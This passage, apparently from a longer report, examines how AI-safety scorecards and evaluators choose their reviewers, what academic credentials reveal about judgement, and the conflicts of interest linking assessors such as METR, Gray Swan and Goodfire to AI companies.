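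These different procedures often select the same people. Bengio served on the institute's first panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. Russell is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, and Newman and Kasirzadeh helped to write it. This overlap shows that the institute's reviewers have standing outside the institute, but it also suggests that an open call for the Index might bring in fewer new people than its critics would hope.

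### Reputation as a safeguard

Forum AI, which uses experts to judge how AI models handle politics and news, believes that the right experts can protect an evaluation from outside pressure. It does not rate companies on safety, but its reasoning applies to any panel of named judges. People who have spent decades building a public reputation have much more to lose by giving in to pressure than anonymous raters do, so Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* treats their prominence itself as a safeguard.

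Forum AI also looks for people who can present opposing arguments fairly, whatever their politics, and whose combined judgement on hard political questions is better than an AI model's. Its last principle is to mix professions. On a disputed military strike, for example, it might combine a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic, because each would notice distortions the others missed. A panel of seven that includes six academics is narrow by that standard.

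The argument about reputation is only partly convincing for the AI Safety Index. Russell is publicly known to be on the panel, but nobody outside the process knows what grade he gave xAI, so a careless grade can't damage his reputation. The Future of Life Institute says it keeps the grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid. That aim is reasonable, particularly for academics who might later want a company's cooperation, but confidentiality removes much of the reputational pressure that Forum AI relies on.

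Reputation can also bias a reviewer. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI, so he would be under pressure to justify giving a developer an A. An expert famous for dismissing such risks would face the opposite pressure. A convenor that relies on reputation therefore needs experts known for different views on AI risk.

### Whether the convenor can pick the verdict

A convenor can influence the grades through its choice of reviewers, without telling them what to write. If it knows what they have already said in public, it can make a fair guess at their grades before it invites them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already said a lot in public, and several of them share its concerns about catastrophic risk.

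The choice of panel probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. In July 2026 no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers who consider that danger remote might have given higher grades for the same preparations, or objected to grading companies on them at all. But they would still have had reason to rank a company with a detailed safety framework above one with none.

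Anthropic has come first under all four panels, but the panels were not independent of one another because the same four permanent members graded companies each time. A better test of whether the ranking depends on who does the grading would be to give the same evidence to a second panel chosen by someone else and compare the results. The institute has reported no such test. Even that test would leave the institute with some influence, because it also selects the indicators and gathers the evidence.

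### Politics and delay

Defenders of the institute's method can point out that more formal procedures can be slow. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) dates the call for applicants to June 2025 and the appointments to 1 June 2026. In those two years the institute published three editions of the Index.

The UN was much quicker, appointing its panel less than six months after creating it, despite having 2,600 applications to consider. An open call does not have to take years, though the EU had to write detailed rules before it could begin.

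The political problems are harder to avoid. UN Geneva (2026) warned that the UN panel's diverse membership and growing geopolitical tensions could make agreement difficult. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that scientists had worked together even during the Cold War. Governments may also want a say in the findings. To encourage their support, the *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published by the Oxford institute that Trager directs, suggested letting a political council amend the panel's annual report by a two-thirds vote, but the UN left the findings to the scientists.

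State nomination would be a worse way to choose reviewers for a scorecard than the institute's current method. The French government would help choose Mistral's reviewers, and the Chinese government would help choose DeepSeek's. Each would have an interest in lenient reviewers for its own companies and harsh ones for their foreign rivals.

The institute could run an open call without involving governments or setting nationality quotas. One call every two years would cover about four editions of the Index. The institute would still make the final choice, as the Commission does, but outsiders could compare that choice with published criteria and declarations of interests. The institute could also give up some control by letting an independent scientific body fill two or three of the seats.

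## What academic credentials show about a reviewer's judgement

A professorship shows that a university valued someone's research and teaching. A prize shows that a committee admired particular work, and a publication record shows that editors and referees accepted the person's papers. None of them was assessing whether the person could grade a company. Six of the seven reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index hold university posts, so anyone who relies on its grades needs to know how well academic success predicts skill at grading companies.

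### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

People who know little about a subject can't check an expert's answers for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what they can go on when two experts disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's objections.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other formal credentials.
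4. Signs of interest or bias.
5. The experts' track records.

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement. Established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those members consider fundamental. An outsider can therefore infer from a doctorate in machine learning that other machine-learning researchers found the holder competent. If the whole field overlooks something, the holder has probably learned to overlook it too.

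This limits how much each extra credentialed reviewer adds. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound policies and 40% of unsound ones, and a reader initially thinks a policy is equally likely to be sound or unsound. One approval raises the chance that it is sound to 67%. Approval from a second, equally reliable reviewer who judges independently raises it to 80%. But if the second reviewer approves whatever the first one does, the chance stays at 67%. In Goldman's analysis, a second opinion counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. He thinks experts in the same field are often influenced by the same people, so five technical AI researchers on a panel may provide fewer than five independent opinions.

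Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. Few people can check in advance a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right can earn the trust of people who never understood the methods.

### Contributing to a field and discussing it

In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough to add to a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. They drew the distinction from their own careers. Sociologists who study physicists often learn to talk about physics, usually without learning to do it.

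Contributory expertise doesn't require a certificate. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, government scientists had to decide how to manage the sheep that grazed there. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how the sheep behaved and where the rainwater went. Collins and Evans, drawing on a study by Brian Wynne, conclude that the farmers' expertise exceeded the scientists' in some respects. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice, although they needed to learn only enough about hill farming to use it, not enough to become farmers themselves.

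Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism. They call the belief that qualifications alone confer this authority "misleading and damaging". But they accept that experience in one field can help in a related one. They call this *referred expertise*. For example, the leader of a large physics project may be unable to build most of its equipment, but experience of building other equipment helps them judge the work.

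### A machine-learning professor grades a whistleblowing policy

Three of the four indicators in the AI Safety Index's chapter on governance and accountability concern whistleblowing. They cover whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

A professor of machine learning grading that chapter would have some useful contributory expertise. The professor would know what an engineer might need to report, such as a dangerous test result left out of a safety report, and whether the manager who receives the complaint is likely to understand it.

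Most of the remaining work belongs to employment law and compliance. It includes checking whether the policy protects contractors, whether staff can go straight to a regulator, and whether another contract takes away what the policy grants. A reviewer who reads only the policy would miss such a contract. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's policy scored reasonably well on quality, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company.

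The professor may have acquired interactional expertise in employment law by working with lawyers or whistleblowers, but the professorship isn't evidence of it. The nearest equivalent to the sheep farmers would be employees who have used such a policy and experienced the consequences. They may know, for example, that a confidential hotline reports to the executive they want to complain about.

Goldman's other kinds of evidence are hard to obtain here. The institute's summary quotes reviewers without naming them, and individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell which arguments are this professor's or judge the professor's track record from past grades. Agreement from the rest of the panel would be more reassuring if some of them knew employment law.

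### Status and accuracy

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether eminent experts give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists, from relative novices to people with decades of experience, in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and one another to do. They then privately answered five to ten factual questions in their field, saw the group's estimates, usually discussed them, and answered again.

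The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even though some groups based their ratings on little more than a one-minute introduction. Participants generally gave higher ratings to people with more experience and, less consistently, to those with more publications and better qualifications. But Burgman and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between these ratings and accuracy in any workshop, before or after discussion. They concluded that the only way to identify the most accurate people was to test them.

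Their result is weaker evidence against credentials than it sounds. In four of the six workshops, the better-regarded people were somewhat more accurate after discussion, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.47. With only 13 to 25 people in each group, even a moderate correlation could easily have failed to reach significance. All the participants had also been invited for their relevant training or experience. The workshops therefore show that status is a poor way to find the best judge among people who are already qualified, but they provide little evidence about whether qualified people judge better than unqualified ones.

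Academic peer review resembles a panel's work more closely, because referees read documents and judge their quality. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) uses editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced referees at one medical journal. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted who wrote the better reviews. However, the editors' ratings were themselves opinions, and a study of one journal can't settle the matter.

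The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known research on experts' forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Doctorates and long experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. Specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules beat them all. The more famous experts tended to be more overconfident, which counts against Forum AI's view that a prominent reputation is a safeguard. Fame may protect experts from outside pressure, but they can also become famous by making bold claims.

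In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Mizrahi uses research of this kind to argue for a more radical conclusion, that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. More recent evidence on forecasting suggests that this claim is too strong.

### AI experts and trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, whose credential is an excellent record of forecasting world events, mostly in geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

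Thirty-eight of the 172 questions have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Expertise of some kind helped, contrary to Mizrahi's claim. But individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

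On AI, the experts had an advantage:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

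Knowledge of the field seems to have helped here, although both groups badly underestimated progress. The advantage rests on only four questions, and AI advanced faster than expected on all of them. Anyone who simply expected faster progress would have done better on all four without understanding the tests.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts on at least one measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the median forecast of task length was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 hours among experts. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, so both groups had probably underestimated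 progress again.

The most important result for safety panels is that the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk by 2100. A good record on short-term questions is therefore little help in deciding which reviewer to believe about an AI catastrophe. The Index grades companies on how well they prepare for such a catastrophe, and neither a professorship nor a forecasting title shows who is best placed to grade them.

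### Cooke's method of testing experts

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that weights experts' judgements by how well they perform on a test. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the method in *Expert Elicitation*. An analyst asks experts about the quantities of interest and includes test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the experts estimate three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance.

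If an expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall outside their range from low to high on about one question in ten. Such an expert would miss three or more questions out of ten about 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time, so an expert who misses five has almost certainly been overconfident.

The full score takes account of all four intervals that the three values create. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

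T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the share of true answers that should fall in interval k (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and sₖ is the share that did. A larger T means a worse match. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. This probability is calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

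The method multiplies each expert's accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because accuracy alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to the product of their two scores. In practice the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the experts' combined answers the best score. The following example assumes 20 test questions, a cutoff of 0.05 and simple values for the information scores.

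| Expert | True answers in each interval | Accuracy score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 83% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 17% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | 0.0004 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and so sounds the most certain, but half the true answers fall outside them. C has no influence on the result, however eminent C may be.

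Experts often fail such tests. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* used four national panels, in which one member passed in France, one in Italy, two in the United Kingdom and none in Spain. Training and experience can still help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions.

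Weighting experts by performance usually gives better combined answers than weighting them equally. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, however, equal weights tended to be more accurate, though they gave much wider ranges.

The tests also need many questions. Critics quoted in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) consider ten questions too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements.

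Calleo points out that Cooke's formula assumes the test questions are independent, when one surprise can affect many of them at once. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Questions about AI benchmarks would be especially prone to this problem, because a single unexpected advance can raise scores on all of them.

### Who does the evaluating

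Much of the testing of AI models and reviewing of their developers happens outside universities. Systematic evidence on the people who do this work is scarce, but the founders of the leading evaluators came from varied backgrounds. Beth Barnes worked on AI alignment at OpenAI before founding METR. Jacob Steinhardt came to Transluce from the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann from a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When they founded Gray Swan, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter were professors at Carnegie Mellon University and Andy Zou was a doctoral student there. One rating of AI companies is the work of a single unaffiliated researcher.

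The field's leaders have ample academic standing. At least four of them sit on the EU's scientific panel, which requires a doctorate or equivalent experience. Their knowledge of auditing, and that of their staff, is harder to establish.

Practitioners quoted in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* see this as a general problem. Fathom, which promotes independent assurance of AI and has donated to AVERI, describes two separate communities, one that understands evidence, independence and what it means to stand behind a written opinion, and another that understands how AI systems fail. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, said that clients can look up evaluators' impressive profiles online, "but have they ever really done any of this?" He wants accreditation, which could benefit an established firm like his, but his question is worth asking about professors too.

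### What credentials are good for

The best argument for credentials is that they are hard to fake. Anyone can call themselves an AI safety expert, but a long publication record takes years of work and has to satisfy many different referees. Credentials are also easy to check, which matters to a convenor with hundreds of possible reviewers. A well-known academic also has a reputation to lose, at least if readers can see the grades they gave.

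Harry Collins, who helped draw attention to expertise without certificates, also warns against ignoring certified expertise. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he objects to analysts who used the idea of "lay expertise" to justify vaccine scares. A panel without technical researchers would struggle to tell a rigorous test for dangerous capabilities from one that only looks impressive.

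Academic credentials mainly measure research. They give little indication of whether someone can trace a company's promise through its contracts, notice what a document leaves out or resist a persuasive executive. A panel that requires them may also exclude compliance officers, former employees and people harmed by AI products. Some of these people might need help to follow the technical evidence, but they can learn. Collins and Evans point to AIDS activists in the United States, who learned the language of science so they could represent patients in discussions of clinical trials.

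Credentials are therefore a reasonable entry requirement for people reviewing the technical parts of an assessment. They are a poor way to choose among people who already meet that requirement, and a poor requirement for people judging corporate governance.

### Better evidence of judgement

A reviewer's dated predictions about companies would show more about their judgement than academic credentials do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. If the reviewers in 2024 had each published a probability that these pledges would survive until 2026, readers could now see who had judged the companies well. The institute could start collecting such forecasts with its next edition and compare them with forecasts by AI models, which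 probably now match superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A reviewer who cannot beat a cheap model on these questions would need to offer something other than forecasting skill.

A candidate's published audits or investigations also show what they looked for, how they reasoned and whether they found anything that others had missed. For the governance chapter, experience of drafting a whistleblowing policy or handling complaints under one is better evidence of judgement than a machine learning prize.

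A convenor can also test the relevant skill directly. For *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, researchers wanted people who could evaluate research on any subject, so they gave participants a quiz on statistics and research methods. The institute could show candidates old whistleblowing policies with the companies' names removed, and ask how likely it was that staff who used each policy later suffered retaliation. The cases should come from several industries, so that one scandal doesn't determine the result.

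Cooke's method could score those answers, but not a company's C+ grade, because no later event will reveal the true grade. The test would show only whether a reviewer judges checkable matters well. Eminent academics might also resent being tested, although only one of the 124 participants in the workshops held by Burgman and colleagues refused to share their estimates.

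## Conflicts of interest and how they are disclosed

A skilled reviewer can still have a reason to prefer one result. A *conflict of interest* is a financial, professional, personal or ideological tie that could bias an assessor or reviewer. Many people with such ties judge fairly, but outsiders can't tell which ones do, and people are poor at noticing their own bias.

Financial auditors have dealt with conflicts of interest for decades, so their rules are a useful yardstick for AI assessors. Those rules use four remedies: banning the tie that creates the conflict, recusing people from work their ties affect, requiring a cooling-off period before someone moves between the assessor and the company it assesses, and disclosure, which tells readers about the tie but leaves it in place. In the United States, auditors of listed companies face many outright bans, and the Securities and Exchange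 Commission (SEC) can punish them for breaches. AI assessors write their own rules and rely much more on disclosure.

### Equity and pay

US auditors may not own any shares in a listed company whose accounts they audit, and neither may their spouses or dependants. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) similarly bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Apollo generally asks companies to pay market rates for its work but, as auditors must, refuses fees that depend on the findings. FAR.AI limits its dependence on for-profit AI developers by capping their contributions at 10% of its annual revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

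People can usually comply with a ban on owning shares by selling them, but a ban covers only the ties it names. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for such gaps in AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal the gift.

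In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar the assessment. American cardiologists are stricter with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Bak-Coleman points out that a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but not vote.

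The company Goodfire assesses was also a possible buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but a rule about existing shares would not have covered the conflict of interest created by a possible sale.

### Past and hoped-for jobs

An auditor who discusses a job with a client must tell their firm and leave the engagement at once. Someone who joins an audit firm from a client may not audit any period in which they worked there. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance post at the client within about a year, the firm can no longer audit that client.

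AEF-1 asks only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time as they evaluate it. That question misses most of what the auditors' rules cover, and Bak-Coleman found three examples:

- One of the evaluators on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, yet could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
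- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Academic journals routinely ask about past competing interests. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could close much of the gap in its disclosure rules by adding a similar time limit and a question about job offers.

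OpenAI's November 2026 terms for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest, which gives OpenAI a say in who is independent enough to assess it. Listed companies also choose their auditors, but US rules give that choice to a committee of independent directors rather than to the managers who prepared the accounts.

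Cooling-off periods work on people who move soon but have little effect on an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic in three years. METR reduces the temptation by paying base salaries that, according to its *Careers* page, compete with those of top AI labs. But base salaries don't include shares, which have made many Anthropic employees rich.

Very long bans would also have a drawback, because much of what an assessor needs to know about training a frontier model is easiest to learn inside a frontier developer. METR's founder, for example, worked at OpenAI. Barring former employees from assessing their old company for a few years, but letting them assess its rivals if they disclose their past employment, would lose less of that knowledge than excluding them altogether.

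### Grants from the convenor

A reviewer may also depend on the organisation that convenes the panel. The Future of Life Institute grades companies but also gives grants to other charities, and a reviewer who hopes for a grant has a reason to please it. The institute says its reviewers have no conflicts of interest, but its preference for academics over industry staff suggests that it meant mainly ties to AI companies rather than ties to itself.

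The institute's July 2026 report has no section where reviewers declare their interests. Of its seven reviewers, Stuart Russell has the best-known links to the institute. He served on its scientific advisory board, led a project that won one of its first AI safety grants in 2015, and signed its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The grant would be too old to count under most disclosure rules, and Russell's standing in the field doesn't depend on the institute, but the Index should still list these links and any that the other six reviewers have.

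Collecting declarations would take little effort, because universities already ask for much of the same information. AI Ethics Lab's *Expert AI Trainer at OpenAI* records that a Rutgers researcher disclosed the paid work he did for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 to the university's conflict-of-interest office, which evaluated it. The institute could ask its academic reviewers for the information they have already given their employers, and add a question about its own grants.

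Panels chosen by governments also have conflicts of interest involving donors. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged conflicts after an investigation found close ties between its AI panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Friendship and shared workplaces

METR discloses that its staff have social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges quotes the disclosure.

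*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the test in METR's conflict policy for how serious a conflict is. Staff write down the full details of every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published them. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

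The SEC applies a similar test to auditors, based on what a reasonable investor would conclude, but it can overrule an auditor who passes their own test. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges over two partners, one of whom had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, while the other had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant. METR has to decide for itself what a reasonable outsider would conclude, and nobody can fine it for being too lenient.

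Friendships are hard to regulate because they have no clear threshold. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, bars reporters from covering an AI company that employs their spouse, but the outlet won't disclose friendships. That rule is workable for a newsroom, but an assessor whose small team spends months inside one company needs stricter rules, such as recusal for close friends and former housemates and a change of team after a fixed period. US audit firms, for example, must change the lead partner on a listed client every five years.

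Past collaboration can compromise an assessor in a similar way. Auditors are not allowed to audit their own work. Apollo Research has published joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents its new assessment of OpenAI's models as building on that work. The experience will make Apollo's evaluators faster and better informed, but they would be slower than outsiders to suspect any flaw in the earlier methods.

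The assessors also have ties to one another. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that donates to AVERI. Bak-Coleman maps many such links and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since many of these donors want AI companies to face more scrutiny, but it is still a good reason to find some assessors without these ties.

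### Commitment to a cause

Auditors may not advocate for their clients, and a lawsuit between an auditor and a client can end the auditor's independence. Some of the institute's reviewers are closer to being opponents of the companies they grade, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, would have to step aside if she were an auditor. In 2024 her group, Encode, asked a court to block OpenAI's change of legal form in a case brought by Elon Musk, whose company xAI the Index also grades. OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode.

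The institute also campaigns. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, among the critics. Three months later the institute published an Index that graded OpenAI on safety frameworks. Epoch AI, by contrast, takes no position on AI policy and does not lobby, although its staff have their own opinions.

No rule can keep people with convictions off a panel, because anyone who has studied catastrophic AI risk for years has reached some view of it. A panel of people who dismiss the risk would be no more neutral. A convenor can still recuse reviewers who are in a legal dispute with a company. It can also keep its own campaign demands out of the criteria, which the institute has not done.

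### The institute's own survey and statement as indicators

Two of the Index's 37 indicators concern the institute's own projects: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The institute organised that statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell signed the statement and now helps to grade companies on the Index.

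Both indicators belong to the Index's section on information sharing, which is one of six sections and has ten indicators. Reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders can't calculate the exact effect on the overall score. If all six sections counted equally and a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, going from the bottom mark of 0 to the top mark of 4.3 on one indicator would add 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Doing so on both would add about 0.14.

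That is too little to change the order of the top three companies. It could still change letter grades, because three companies finished just below a boundary in the institute's July 2026 results:

| Company | Score | Grade | Next grade up | Points short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- at 2.7 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ at 2.3 | 0.02 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- at 0.7 | 0.05 |

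Under these assumptions, xAI could have avoided an F by answering the institute's questions.

The survey is easy to defend as an indicator because it collects information that reviewers need, such as details of whistleblowing policies, and a company that refuses to answer is being less open. The statement is much harder to defend, since a company can run careful tests, protect whistleblowers and still think that a ban is bad policy. Marking it down for that view measures agreement with the institute and gives critics an easy reason to dismiss the other 36 indicators. The institute names both items openly, so readers can discount them, but the Index would lose almost nothing by dropping the statement.

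### Zico Kolter, Gray Swan and OpenAI

Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI agents' behaviour in December 2026, in which an OpenAI model cheated least. One of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, also helps to govern OpenAI. He was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. OpenAI soon made him chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a model it considers unsafe. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, lists him among the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is one of two who aren't also on the company's board.

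Under the rule for auditors, even full disclosure of a conflict would not be enough. A firm cannot audit a company if one of the firm's partners or shareholders sits on the company's board, however honest that person is.

There is no evidence that Kolter influenced the tracker. A test with a fixed scoring method leaves less room for favouritism than a panel's grades, though someone still has to choose the scenarios and define cheating. Kolter's job at OpenAI is to find safety problems, so he has a reason to want honest results. He also has a reason to prefer favourable ones, because a model that cheated often would reflect badly on the committee that oversees its safety.

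Readers of such a ranking need to know about his post at OpenAI, any shares he holds in Gray Swan, any work he did on the tracker, and which ranked companies are Gray Swan customers. Even if the tracker carries a full disclosure, others can leave it out when they report the results. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, put the word "independent" in the headline. Gray Swan could address the problem more thoroughly by asking an assessor with no link to OpenAI to choose new scenarios and rerun the comparison.

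### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, pointing first to social ties between the two. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably disqualify METR. Gyges challenges METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

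Gyges also objects to METR's financial ties, and puts the value of its free tokens in the millions of dollars. Gyges points out that METR received another $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

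The remaining objections would apply even if METR had no conflicts of interest. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, so METR's staff know they could lose their access if they write an unwelcome report.

METR's conduct since then is the best reply to the suspicion that friendship would lead it to protect Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version and calculated from it that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR could have kept quiet about the figure, but two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading it published its suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about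 how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation.

The episode isn't conclusive. Investors may have liked the news that Anthropic's research was going twice as fast, and METR has yet to publish a finding from inside Anthropic that would clearly do the company serious harm. METR's independence also varies between projects. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's summary, whereas an auditor would be in serious trouble for letting a client edit the audit opinion.

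Gyges makes a sound point about staffing but overstates it. He guesses that only a tiny fraction of METR's employees work directly on evaluating models, but METR lists 25 technical staff. That is enough to answer a few well-chosen questions about one company, though far too few to supervise everything it does. METR has also never claimed to be a regulator. Dario Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors, and Gyges blames METR for not correcting it.

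These replies don't refute the point about authority. Anthropic would lose public trust by expelling METR, particularly after advertising its presence, but it would lose the least when the public wasn't watching. METR is therefore a useful source of information about Anthropic but a weak restraint on it.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have endorsed conditions that would make such assessors harder to punish. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also says embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the companies. The signatories include Russell, Robert Trager (another of the institute's reviewers) and the heads of Transluce, SaferAI and FAR.AI. The letter has no legal force and would not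 prevent a company from ending an assessor's access.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

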